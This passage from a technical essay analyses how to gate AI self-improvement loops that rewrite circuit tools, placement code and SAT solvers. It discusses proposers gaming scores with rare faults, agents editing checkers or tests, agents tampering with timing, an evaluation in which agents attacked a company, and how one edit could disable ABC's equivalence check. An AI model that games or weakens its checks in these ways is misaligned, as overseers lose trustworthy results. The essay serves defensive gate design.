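|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1.2 | 0.900 + 0.120 = 1.020 | Accepted |
| B | 99% | 2.0 | 0.891 + 0.200 = 1.091 | Rejected |

The wrong candidate wins, and changing the weights to 0.99 and 0.01 puts A ahead again, 1.0020 to 1.0001. But a third candidate that is twice as fast as the reference and fails only one test in a thousand would score 1.0090 and beat both.

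No fixed weight on correctness solves the problem, because the penalty shrinks with the share of inputs on which the candidate fails. The adder that drops its longest carry fails on only one pair of inputs in 2^32. Even if the loop could measure that share exactly and weighted correctness a billion times as heavily as speed, the penalty would be only about 0.23, and an extra speedup of 0.24 would outweigh it. A search for high scores will therefore tend to find faster candidates with rare faults.

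A correctness gate with a veto rejects any change that produces a wrong answer, however much speed it adds. Trade-offs between two other scores are still harmless. For example, Yu and Ren's loop may keep a change that makes a circuit shallower but slightly larger, because the change has already passed the equivalence check. If the task is approximate, someone has to set the acceptable error in advance, and the gate then rejects changes that exceed it.

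### What to compare each candidate with

If each version is exactly equivalent to the one before it, the latest is also equivalent to the original. Differences allowed by a tolerance, however, can add up. Suppose the gate accepts a numerical routine when its results are within 0.0001 of the current version's. After a hundred promotions, the results can differ from the original's by 0.01, a hundred times the intended error, even though every version passed.

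That is the worst case, but the loop may come close to it. Lower precision often saves time, so candidates that use the whole tolerance tend to score better, and similar shortcuts may well push the results the same way. If the steps moved the results in random directions, the total would typically be nearer 0.001. Percentage changes also compound, so a hundred increases of 1% multiply a quantity by 2.7. A time limit that the loop sets relative to the current version can drift in the same way.

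The remedy is to compare every candidate with the fixed reference, which keeps the total error within 0.0001 however many steps the loop takes. All the steps share this allowance, and once they have used it up, the gate rejects further shortcuts. The loop then improves more slowly, but only because the remaining gains would break the requirement.

Some rules for test suites also allow drift. If a candidate only has to pass at least as many tests as the current version, it can fix one test and break another. Repeated swaps can break features that worked at the start while the count stays the same. Requiring each candidate to pass every test that the reference passed prevents this.

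Comparing candidates with the fixed reference instead of the current state has another advantage when the gate checks refinement, as Alive2 does. Suppose the reference allows a result to be either 0 or 1, and the current state returns 0. A candidate that returns 1 is acceptable under the reference, but a comparison with the current state would reject it.

Speed is different because the candidate has to be compared with the state. The loop should time the two side by side, since an old measurement of the state may have been taken on a less busy machine.

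### What the proposer may edit and read

The proposer needs to change the files it is improving and nothing else. If it can edit the checker, the tests or the timing code, it can raise its results without doing the work. Read access needs more thought, because it is useful for some items and dangerous for others:

| Item | Edit | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Files under improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Specification and reference | No | Yes |
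| Visible tests | No | Yes |
| Proof checker | No | Harmless only if the checker is sound |
| Hidden tests, their expected answers and random seeds | No | No |
| Timing code | No | No |
| Log | No | Selected parts |

A proposer that has read the hidden tests can write a program that handles only those cases. Knowing how a sound proof checker works gives no such advantage, because a wrong candidate has no valid proof. But widely used checkers have had bugs, so withholding their code is also prudent.

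File permissions alone do not protect the gate, because the gate has to run the candidate. The candidate should run in a separate process that cannot write to the gate's files or memory, and the gate should compute the verdict and the running time outside that process. Candidates that interfere with their own measurement are a practical concern with GPU kernels, for example. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

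Miao and colleagues limit each edit to one named part of the program, or to two or three parts when the loop tries a larger change. This makes edits easier to review and undo, but the certificates alone decide whether a version is correct. Yu and colleagues also withheld part of the score, the competition's official measure of running time, from their agent until after cycle 33, so that it would improve the solver in general instead of finding tricks that suit that measure.

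*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies the same separation to software that controls what AI agents may do. The acceptance tests for a new feature exist before the feature does, so the system cannot choose its own target. The part that proposes improvements can change only policy rules. Changes that make the rules stricter take effect automatically, but a person must approve changes that loosen them. Soni tested the method only on his own system, so its results elsewhere are unknown.

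### From error rates to errors in a run

A weak gate cannot become sound just by being separated from the proposer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when programs propose new programs with no bound on what these may do, no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate makes random choices or is hidden from the proposer. Bounding the evaluation and the number of proposals removes the obstacle, but the guarantee then covers only the bounded score, which can rise in every round while the true score falls. For most loops, the useful question is therefore how often the gate errs.

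Three numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- q is the share of candidates that are wrong.
- β is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates that the gate accepts.
- α is the share of correct candidates that the gate accepts.

Of N candidates, qN are wrong, and the gate accepts qβN of them. The other (1 − q)N are correct, and the gate accepts (1 − q)αN of those. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is therefore

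qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)α).

With q = 0.5, β = 0.02 and α = 0.9, the fraction of accepted candidates that are wrong is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.45), or 2.2%. If errors are independent, the probability that 50 accepted candidates are all correct is 0.978^50, or about 33%. So a gate that rejects 98% of wrong candidates still has about a 67% chance of letting at least one error into a run of 50 accepted candidates.

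The result depends heavily on the proposer. With the same gate:

| Share of candidates that are wrong (q) | Share of accepted candidates that are wrong | Chance of at least one error in 50 acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 67% |
| 90% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 69% | over 99.9% |

Correct improvements usually become harder to find as a run goes on. If q rises for this reason, later acceptances are less trustworthy than early ones, even though the gate has not changed.

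Errors are more common among promoted candidates than among accepted ones, because the loop promotes only accepted candidates that also score better, and a program that skips part of its work is often faster. Suppose half of the wrong candidates that pass the gate beat the state's score, but only 5% of the correct ones do. The odds of being wrong are then ten times higher for a promoted candidate than for an accepted one, and the share of errors rises from 2.2% of accepted candidates to 18% of promoted ones. Five promotions would have a 63% chance of including at least one error.

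Independence is a rough assumption, because a proposer may repeat the same mistake and later candidates inherit errors from the state. When errors cluster, more runs have none, but a run with one is likely to have several.

A gate's accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to accept wrong candidates or reject correct ones. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong. One gate accepts no wrong candidates and 80% of correct ones, while another accepts 20% of wrong candidates and all correct ones. Both are 90% accurate, but about 17% of the candidates the second gate accepts are wrong. Both kinds of error occur in practice. On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* finds that verifiers written by a language model mainly err by rejecting correct solutions, whereas the benchmark's official verifiers more often accept wrong ones. Agents judging their own work can be dangerously lenient. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust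 Their Own Verification?* (2026), they passed about 90% of correct candidates but also 39% of wrong ones.

Discarding rejected candidates has one clear benefit over trying to repair the state. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) considers an agent that needs every step of a task to succeed. At 95% reliability per step, ten steps succeed together only about 60% of the time. A check after each step can help, but if a false alarm leads the agent to "fix" a correct step, the fix may break it. The check then improves reliability only if

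(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b,

where p is the probability that a step is correct, c the share of errors that the check catches, r the share of those that the agent repairs, f the false alarm rate, and b the share of false alarms that end in damage. With p = 0.95, c = 0.6, r = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the check does harm once b exceeds about 16%. A correctness-gated loop leaves its state alone after a rejection, so b is zero.

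Once the builder knows α and β, they can calculate q from the overall acceptance rate, a, in the loop's log. Since a = qβ + (1 − q)α, q = (α − a) / (α − β). If the gate above accepts 12% of all candidates, q is about 0.89, and about 15% of the accepted candidates are wrong.

### Measuring false acceptance with planted faults

β cannot be estimated from the log, because the log counts a wrong candidate as a success if it passes the gate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) demonstrated this with a loop whose error rate, as computed with the verifier, stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Measuring β requires candidates that are known to be wrong.

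The usual method is to plant an error in a correct program, such as a changed comparison or a dropped carry, and submit the result to the gate. Software testers call these altered programs *mutants* and use them to find weaknesses in test suites. The share of mutants that the gate accepts is an estimate of β.

Even if the gate rejects every fault in the test, β may not be zero. If β were 1%, the gate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of rejecting 300 independent faults in a row. So when it accepts none of 300, the builder can take 1% as a 95% upper bound on β. In general, the bound after n faults with no acceptances is about 3/n. If the gate accepts one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

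With q = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a 1% bound on β still allows a 42% chance of at least one error in 50 acceptances. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a β of about 0.09%, and to support that figure, the gate would have to reject every one of about 3,200 planted faults.

Each accepted fault needs inspection, because some changes do not alter a program's behaviour. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had language models plant faults in short programs and examined 65 that an extended test suite had missed. Nine were equivalent to the original, so accepting them was right. Another 49 were serious bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. For example, one function counted how often one string occurs in another, and its tests never included an empty string. For other faults, the task was unclear. One task was to merge three dictionaries, but it did not specify which value to keep when they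 share a key.

Repeated faults also distort the estimate. If 300 planted faults are ten copies each of 30 different ones, the upper bound is nearly 10%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore excludes duplicates and equivalent programs from the mutations it counts as useful.

The hardest condition to meet is that planted faults must resemble the proposer's own errors. Suppose one in ten of the proposer's errors is a rare-input fault that the gate never catches, and the planted set contains no such faults. The test may then suggest a β below 1% when the real figure is at least 10%. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the case for planted faults to two assumptions from 1978: that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their errors are small, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Studies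 of conventional software support using mutants in place of real bugs, but the paper found no earlier systematic comparison for deep learning. The first assumption also may not hold for a language model that rewrites whole functions and is rewarded for speed.

Real errors from the same proposer are better material, but they should be errors that some other check identified, such as a proof or an expert's review. Candidates that the gate has rejected are useless here because they are errors it already catches. The set also needs to be renewed when the proposer changes. Rajput and colleagues found that one fixed verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a small model and 55% of those from a much larger one.

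The builder can avoid the problem of realism by auditing a random sample of accepted candidates with a stronger check. If 300 audited candidates are all correct, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of accepted candidates are wrong. This estimate doesn't require knowing q, α or β. Massalin's proof procedure provided this kind of evidence about the superoptimizer's quick tests. An audit needs a strong check that is practical to run on a few hundred candidates, and many software projects lack one.

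Planted faults can also show whether the gate works at all. Soni requires every check to come with deliberately broken models that it must reject, because "a checker that cannot fail proves nothing". These models stay in the test suite, so a later change that disables the checker will fail a test. A single invalid certificate would expose a proof checker that prints "verified" when it should report a failure.

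### How repeated queries wear out a held-out set

Tests that the proposer cannot read still leak information through their results. If the loop keeps a candidate because it scored better on the hidden tests, the next candidate starts from a program partly fitted to those tests. After many rounds, the score on them may no longer predict the score on new tests.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled each example +1 or −1 at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and 10,000 in a held-out set, then kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both. A classifier that combined the 500 strongest of these appeared to be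 over 63% accurate on the held-out set, but was only about 50% accurate on fresh data.

Ordinary statistics would not have predicted an error of 13 percentage points. If someone fixes k classifiers in advance and tests them on n examples, the probability that at least one measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the probability that every measurement is within 3 points of the truth is above 99.9%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that such bounds fail here because they require the model to be independent of the held-out data, and earlier results from that data have shaped the model.

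How fast a set becomes unreliable with reuse depends on how much each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the answers so far fit into k bits, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, whereas a score with four decimal places can carry about 13. Verdicts that are nearly always the same reveal even less. If a loop makes 100 queries and receives the rarer verdict at most three times, there are only 166,751 possible sequences of verdicts, compared with 2^100 if there is no such restriction. SparseValidate, one of Dwork and colleagues' methods, relies on this count. It limits both the number of queries and the number of failed validations, and stops answering when either limit is reached.

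Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's results on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise it releases the held-out result with random noise added and counts the query against a limited budget. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false gain.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their error rate on hidden data:

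1. Keep the best error rate released so far.
2. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, release the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, release the old rate again.

With a step of 0.01, submissions with error rates of 0.300, 0.296, 0.284 and 0.276 would receive 0.30, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28. The team learns nothing from small fluctuations, and few answers give new information because the error rate can fall by a full step only about a hundred times. When a competition releases every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. Under the Ladder, the bound grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, and the same increase in submissions raises it by about a quarter.

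The hidden set wears out much more slowly when nobody tries to exploit the scores. On submissions from a real competition, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting and no significant difference between the Ladder and the usual leaderboard, but the usual leaderboard did badly against a deliberate attack. An automated proposer may fall somewhere between ordinary competitors and a deliberate attacker, since it can make thousands of queries and the loop selects whatever raises the score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the hidden set is small.

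By the same reasoning, a gate should return only its verdict, count the queries, and replace its hidden tests after a set number of queries. A sound proof needs none of these precautions because it remains valid whatever the proposer has learned. A gate with a reference program can also avoid most of the problem by generating new random inputs after each candidate is final and using the reference to compute the right answers.

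Even with fresh inputs, a faulty program can pass if it is resubmitted enough times. One that passes a random test 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The gate should therefore look up each candidate in the log and refuse any it has already rejected. Slightly altered copies will get past that lookup, so the final evaluation still needs separate tests that the loop has never queried.

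## Improving a logic synthesis tool and circuit designs

A self-improvement loop can improve circuits by changing them directly or by changing the synthesis tool that optimises them. Equivalence checking can gate both kinds of loop, but when the loop changes the tool, the proofs cover only the circuits that the tool produced during the run.

### What a logic synthesis tool does

Engineers usually describe a chip at *register-transfer level* (RTL), in a language such as Verilog, by stating what each register will hold after the next clock tick. Logic synthesis turns this description into a network of gates, and other tools then position the gates and connect them with wires. ABC, the program that Yu and Ren's loop rewrites, works on the network of gates. The Berkeley Logic Synthesis and Verification Group's *Going Places with ABC* lists synthesis, technology mapping and equivalence checking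 among ABC's functions.

ABC represents logic as an *and-inverter graph*. Every node is a two-input AND, and any connection can carry a mark that inverts its signal. "b or c" takes one node, because it equals "not (not b and not c)". The circuit ab + ac has three nodes, one for each product and one for the OR, while the equivalent a(b + c) has two. Both have a depth of two, meaning the longest path from an input to the output passes through two nodes.

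Several kinds of optimisation pass shrink the graph. *Rewriting* replaces small groups of nodes with smaller equivalent groups, *refactoring* does the same for larger groups, and *resubstitution* rebuilds a node from signals that already exist elsewhere in the graph. Engineers chain passes into a *flow*, and the order matters because each pass changes the graph that the next one works on. In an example from the documentation of UC Berkeley's *ABC*, a short flow cuts a circuit called i10 from 2,396 nodes to 1,851 and its depth from 37 to 35. The rewriting takes 0.18 seconds, and checking that the two versions are equivalent takes 0.41 seconds.

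The number of nodes is only a rough guide to a circuit's size, because a factory builds circuits from a library of ready-made cells. *Technology mapping* chooses the cells. For each node, the mapper lists *cuts*, which are small sets of signals that determine the node's value, and looks for a cell that computes the node from one of those sets. In standard chip technology, an AND cell and an OR cell have six transistors each, so building a(b + c) from them takes twelve. A mapper that treats both nodes as one function can instead use a six-transistor cell that computes "not a(b + c)" and a two-transistor inverter, for a total of eight.

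After mapping, engineers judge a circuit mainly by area and timing. Delay is the time the slowest signal takes to reach its destination. *Slack* is the time left before a signal's deadline, so a path that takes 1,100 picoseconds when the clock allows 1,000 has a slack of −100 picoseconds. *Static timing analysis* calculates slack by adding up delays along the paths, without simulating the circuit. Larger cells can drive signals faster, so reducing delay often increases area, and researchers commonly multiply the two to get a single score. Finding the best network and finding the best mapping are both NP-hard, so ABC relies on rules of thumb that experts tuned by hand. The agents try to improve these rules.

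### One cycle of self-evolved ABC

Yu and Ren's copy of ABC has more than 1.2 million lines of C in over 4,000 files, compared with about 850,000 lines in the public version. Before the first cycle, an agent surveyed research software that could serve as a starting point. For choosing the order of passes, it picked FlowTune, which already runs as a command inside ABC. Many newer alternatives control ABC from outside, so they offer little ABC code to evolve. Yu and Ren also wrote a tutorial for the agents on how to add commands and change data structures.

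Each cycle takes two to three hours and runs as follows:

1. A planning agent reads the results of the previous cycle and the coding agents' proposals, and decides which part of ABC to change next.
2. Three coding agents work in separate directories. One changes how ABC orders its passes and when it stops. Another changes how the mapper lists, discards and scores cuts. The last works on logic minimisation, which includes passes such as rewriting. All the agents run on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.
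3. The loop compiles the whole program. If compilation fails, the coding agent receives the error messages and tries again.
4. The new ABC optimises every benchmark circuit, and an equivalence check compares each result with the original circuit. A single mismatch ends the cycle.
5. If every circuit passes, 87 machines run all the benchmarks through eight flows, which combine optimisation, mapping, buffering (adding cells that strengthen signals) and the choice of cell sizes in different ways. The main scores are the worst slack and the final area, calculated for a 7-nanometre cell library. The loop also records intermediate measures, such as the depth of the graph and the number of cuts the mapper discarded.
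6. Improvements go into the "champion" version, which is the loop's state. If a change makes the results worse, the loop rolls back the affected part. The planner may keep a mixed result if it seems likely to combine well with changes elsewhere.

A written rulebase limits how each agent may change thresholds, cost formulas and search strategies. The planner can relax a rule that keeps blocking useful edits, so the loop can start with cautious changes and attempt larger ones later. Yu and Ren write that "global safety constraints" limit this power, but they don't list the constraints. Relaxing a rule about how far a threshold may move is fairly harmless, because the equivalence check still examines the resulting circuits. But the planner should not be able to relax a rule that keeps agents away from the checker, because the gate depends on the checker. Soni's release gates are stricter and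 require a person's approval before any rule is loosened.

### Gains, costs and failed algorithms

Yu and Ren tested each evolved part alone and in combination. Their score, averaged over the benchmarks, corresponds to area multiplied by delay, and lower is better.

| Version of ABC | Score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified ABC | 1.21 |
| ABC with existing research extensions (the baseline) | 1.00 |
| Baseline with evolved mapping | 0.988 |
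| Baseline with evolved flow tuning | 0.962 |
| Baseline with evolved logic minimisation | 0.957 |
| Evolved logic minimisation and mapping | 0.942 |
| Evolved flow tuning and mapping | 0.939 |
| Evolved flow tuning and logic minimisation | 0.924 |
| All three evolved | 0.917 |

The loop therefore improved the baseline by 8.3%. The final version is 24% better than unmodified ABC, but about 70% of that gain came from adding research code that people had already written. Mapping contributed least, lowering the score by only 0.007 once the other two parts had evolved.

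Worst slack improved by 8 to 9% on average, and by 12 to 15% on several arithmetic circuits. These percentages can be misleading because they depend on the clock period. Shortening a path from 1,100 to 1,091 picoseconds reduces its delay by less than 1%, but with a 1,000-picosecond clock period it improves the slack by 9%.

The language model cost about $2,400 in total, not counting the 87 machines. About $1,400 of this went to preparation, mostly for the agents to study ABC's code. At $60 to $80 a cycle, the remaining $1,000 would pay for roughly 12 to 17 cycles.

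The agents did best when ABC already contained something similar to build on. They adjusted neglected thresholds, made scoring rules account for depth, and added conditions under which a rule applies. Entirely new algorithms failed more often: some did not compile, some crashed, and others produced subtly wrong circuits that the agents could not fix. Yu and Ren give no failure counts, so it is hard to tell how much more often these algorithms failed. They conclude that agents currently perform well only with enough guidance from domain knowledge.

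### What the equivalence check leaves open

Yu and Ren describe their check as sound for all the benchmarks. That is right if the checker itself works, because each proof covers every possible input to a benchmark circuit. But the loop is improving a tool that people will use on other circuits. Suppose a new rewriting rule gives a wrong result only on an unusual arrangement of nodes, which one circuit in 200 contains. If the benchmarks were 100 circuits drawn at random from those that people use, there would be a 61% chance that none of them contained it. The faulty rule would then pass the gate and later damage someone's design.

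Users can protect themselves by checking every circuit that the evolved tool produces. On i10, the check takes about twice as long as the rewriting, but less than half a second. Checking large multipliers can take far longer, and sometimes the check will not finish. If a check fails or does not finish, users of Yu and Ren's version can run the original command instead and check its output, because the evolved commands are kept alongside the originals, with a cycle number in their names.

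The benchmarks also test only part of the program, and according to the documentation of UC Berkeley's ABC, "there is no comprehensive regression test." The loop would not detect an edit to shared code that broke a command none of the eight flows uses. Yu and Ren also do not list ABC's own running time among the measures they collect, so a change might make the tool much slower without lowering its score.

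The 8.3% gain has a similar limitation because it was measured on the same collections of circuits that guided the planner. Every cycle runs all the benchmarks and passes detailed results to the planner, and Yu and Ren mention no circuits held out from this feedback. Some of the gain may therefore come from rules that suit these particular circuits. Running only a dozen or so cycles limits overfitting, but each cycle gives the planner a large table of measurements. Keeping one benchmark collection for a single test at the end would have given a better estimate of the gain on new designs.

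### A checker inside the program it checks

The two commands that perform the equivalence check, cec and dsat, are part of ABC, the program that the agents rewrite. The agent for logic minimisation works in the directory src/base/abci. A copy of ABC in foss-fpga-tools, a public collection of chip-design software, shows that this directory normally contains the files for rewriting, refactoring and resubstitution, as well as abcVerify.c, abcMiter.c and abcSat.c. Mishchenko's *abcVerify.c* (2005) contains routines that compare two circuits, and Mishchenko's *abc.c* (2005), in the same directory, implements the cec and dsat commands.

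Yu and Ren customised their copy of ABC, so its files may differ, but they say the agent worked in the same directory. They do not report locking the checking code or using an untouched copy of ABC for the checks. As they describe it, one of the agents had permission to edit part of the correctness gate for its own changes.

An agent could accidentally weaken the check. It might introduce a bug while speeding up a routine that both the optimiser and the checker use. If the bug made both misread a circuit in the same way, versions that are not equivalent could pass the check. If the optimiser and the checker run in the same process, a faulty optimisation could also overwrite memory that the checker needs. Yu and Ren report no such incident, and their evolved code mostly adds new commands beside the old ones, which makes this kind of failure less likely. But a low number of detected errors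 is poor evidence that the check works, because a broken checker would also detect few errors.

A small edit could disable the check. One routine in Mishchenko's file builds the miter, runs a SAT solver, and prints "undecided" if the result is −1, "not equivalent" if it is 0, and "equivalent" if it is anything else. Another routine replays each counterexample to confirm that it is real, but neither routine produces a certificate of equivalence, so the gate has to accept an "equivalent" verdict without proof.

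The code also contains a bug that no agent introduced. One routine splits a large circuit into parts and checks them one at a time. If simplification alone shows that a part differs, the routine prints that the circuits are not equivalent and stops checking, but it does not update the variable that records the overall result. It then prints "Networks are equivalent." A gate that read only the last line would accept the incorrect circuit. Yu and Ren do not specify which options they used with the checking commands, so their gate may never have called this routine. They also do not explain what happens after an "undecided" result. They write that a mismatch or a counterexample ends the cycle, but an undecided check produces neither.

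These problems are easy to fix. The builder of the loop can compile the original ABC before the first cycle and store it where the agents cannot write. The evolved version then saves its output to a file, and the stored version compares that file with the original circuit. A checker from a different developer would add protection because it is less likely to share ABC's bugs. In every cycle, the gate should also check a circuit with a planted fault, such as a benchmark with one output inverted, which it should reject.

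### Loops that change the design itself

If the state is a circuit, the checker can easily be a separate program that the proposer never modifies, and a circuit that passes needs no further checks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CktEvo*, built a loop of this kind for RTL code. It works on 11 open-source designs, including processors, controllers and a neural-network engine, each with 611 to 12,285 lines of Verilog. In each iteration, synthesis and timing tools identify the largest or slowest parts of the design. An analyser traces these parts to specific lines of code, and a language model proposes a change to those lines. After fixing simple syntax errors, the loop compares the candidate with the original design using Synopsys Formality, a commercial equivalence checker. Only versions that pass can enter the archive from which later candidates start. A run ends after 50 iterations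 or four hours.

Because most edits are local, the checker saves time by examining only a few modules. If every changed module behaves as before at its boundary, the whole design does too. However, checking modules separately would reject a correct change that moves work from one module to another.

Some of the accepted edits are hard to verify. Shi and colleagues inspected the models' changes and found merged state flags and the removal of redundant pipeline registers. These edits change the set of registers, so a simple combinational check can't verify them. Shi and colleagues do not explain how their check handled these cases.

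The size of the improvement depends heavily on the tool that does the synthesis. Shi and colleagues ran the loop with Yosys, an open-source tool, and again with the commercial Synopsys Design Compiler at high effort. With DeepSeek-v3 as the proposer, the average reductions were:

| Synthesis tool | Area | Delay | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 2.80% | 7.92% | 10.50% |
| Design Compiler | 0.77% | 1.01% | 1.77% |

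Design Compiler, the commercial tool, often turned the original and the rewritten code into the same gates, so the rewriting gained nothing. For example, the delay of a hardware security module fell by 35% with Yosys but not at all with Design Compiler, and three of the 11 designs did not improve with Design Compiler. Changing the tool also mattered far more than changing the code. On the original designs, the average product of area and delay was 91% lower with Design Compiler than with Yosys. Much of the loop's improvement with Yosys came from optimizations that a stronger synthesis tool makes anyway. The equivalence check cannot detect this, because all the versions are correct. A loop for a real product should therefore score designs with the tools that will produce the final chip.

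The same issue arose with AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU, one of Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues gave the system a heavily optimised Verilog description of an arithmetic circuit in the chip's matrix-multiplication unit, with the aim of reducing area and power without changing the function. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis tools used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement, so the benefit was a cleaner description at an earlier stage. Human review was practical because the designers had only one small edit to check. A loop that promoted hundreds of edits would have to rely much more on its automatic check.

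### Physical design and estimated scores

After synthesis chooses the cells, *placement* gives each one a position on the chip and *routing* draws the wires. Wire length affects speed and power, but it is not known exactly until routing is complete, so placement tools estimate it with *half-perimeter wirelength*. For each group of cells that a wire must connect, they find the smallest rectangle around the connection points and add its width and height.

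For points at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), the rectangle measures 4 by 3 and the estimate is 7, which is also the shortest possible length for wires that run only horizontally and vertically. For the four corners of a unit square, the estimate is 2, but the shortest wiring has a length of 3. Real wires may be even longer if they have to go around crowded areas.

In *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration*, Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve the final placement stage of OpenROAD, an open-source suite for physical design. This stage moves cells to permitted positions without overlaps, shifts them to shorten the wires, and mirrors some cells. Because the stage isn't meant to change the cells' logic, the correctness check tests whether the placement is legal.

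Unlike in self-evolved ABC, the agents may not edit the checker. Zheng and colleagues warn that agents with unrestricted access could bypass the legality check or alter the program that reads the scores, so they protect both, along with the input designs, the sequence of commands and the evaluation scripts. The loop rejects a candidate that changes any of these, fails to build, produces an illegal placement or exceeds the runtime limit. It also requires evidence, such as a counter, that the new code ran. Otherwise, the loop could credit an improvement to code that never ran and build later candidates on a false explanation.

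A "teacher" agent reviews the results and directs several "student" agents, which edit the code. The teacher reviews all the steps of placement because a gain in one step can disappear in the next. For instance, a new way of removing overlaps may shorten the estimated wirelength but leave an arrangement that the following step can hardly improve.

Across nine tasks, the best versions reduced estimated wirelength by an average of 1.78% while taking at most twice as long as the original tool. Tuning the tool's public settings reduced it by 0.38%. When Zheng and colleagues also considered running time in choosing versions, the reduction was 1.68% with only 11% more time. The loop also repaired illegal placements on some especially difficult layouts.

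These figures describe wirelength before routing, so the effect on the finished chip may differ. A loop could lower the estimate by packing cells so tightly that the wires have to take long detours, and the legality check would still accept the placement. Routing every candidate would take a lot of computation, but routing only those about to become the new state would catch many false gains. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) uses measurements from later in the design process. Its agents plan each edit with build checks, unit tests and short runs of the design flow, followed by measurements of timing, routing and violations of manufacturing rules. These tests are easier to extend to new parts of the suite than a proof, but they can miss rare faults.

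Zheng and colleagues evolve a separate version of the placement tool for each target design, and *GR-Evolve* (2026) does the same with the program that plans the approximate routes of wires. This makes gating much easier, because each tool has to produce only one good result, which the evaluator can check directly. Held-out designs are unnecessary because no one claims that the tool will work equally well on other designs. If an engineer later uses the tool on another chip, or even on a revised version of the same one, the new output needs its own checks.

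## Improving solvers that must prove their answers

A loop that rewrites a SAT solver changes a tool, as self-evolved ABC does, but it can use a better gate. ABC's output contains no evidence that it is correct, so the gate has to compare it with the original circuit. A solver can attach a certificate to every definite answer, such as an assignment, a DRAT proof or an inductive invariant. The checker needs only the problem and the certificate, without a reference solver, a list of known answers or any information about the rewritten code.

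A solver can also report "unknown" or run out of time, and neither counts as an error. The gate can therefore require every answer to be correct, even if the solver leaves some questions unanswered.

Solver developers had adopted this standard before language models began to write solvers. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires entrants in the Main track, which is for solvers that run on a single processor, to certify both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. Without certificates, a false "unsatisfiable" can easily go unnoticed. The PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO*, a results page for solvers of a related problem, warns that the "unsatisfiable" answers it lists are not reliable, because the organisers check only that no other solver found a solution.

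### PAR-2, the usual score

Solver developers mostly rank their programs by *PAR-2*, the average score over all the problems, where lower is better. A solver's score on a problem is its running time if it gives a correct answer within the time limit T, and 2T otherwise.

Suppose the limit is 5,000 seconds and there are four formulas. Solver A solves three of them in 100, 400 and 1,500 seconds and times out on the fourth, which counts as twice the limit, so its PAR-2 is (100 + 400 + 1,500 + 10,000) / 4 = 3,000. Solver B solves all four, in 2,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 4,000 seconds, but its PAR-2 is also 3,000. On a set of 400 formulas, solving one more lowers PAR-2 by 12.5 to 25 seconds.

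*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* scores a wrong answer as 2T, the same as a timeout, so a solver that is about to run out of time loses nothing by guessing. If the scorer only compared "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" with a list of known results, guessing would often improve the score. Requiring a certificate removes that benefit because a guess comes without a proof, and a veto on invalid answers penalizes guessing.

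### Seventy cycles on a SAT solver

In September 2025 Yu and colleagues published SATLUTION, the loop with staged checks and 800 machines described earlier. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition, four of them versions of Kissat. One Claude model planned the changes and another wrote the code. The agents could combine ideas from all five solvers, but the result had to be one sequential program rather than a collection of solvers running side by side.

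The gate ran each new version on the 115 easy formulas, then checked that version's assignments and DRAT proofs on the larger set. The loop scored the version on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition only after these checks.

Yu and colleagues adopted this order after early experiments in which they validated answers only at the end of a full benchmark run. Each faulty version wasted at least an hour and a half, and its misleading results affected the plan for the next cycle. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes another loop, AutoModSAT, which checks assignments and DRAT proofs after measuring performance and updating the solver. A late check can still keep an unsound solver out of the final result, but the search may spend many rounds building on that solver first.

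SATLUTION discarded the four versions that failed validation, the 11 that crashed, and the nine that became much slower. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

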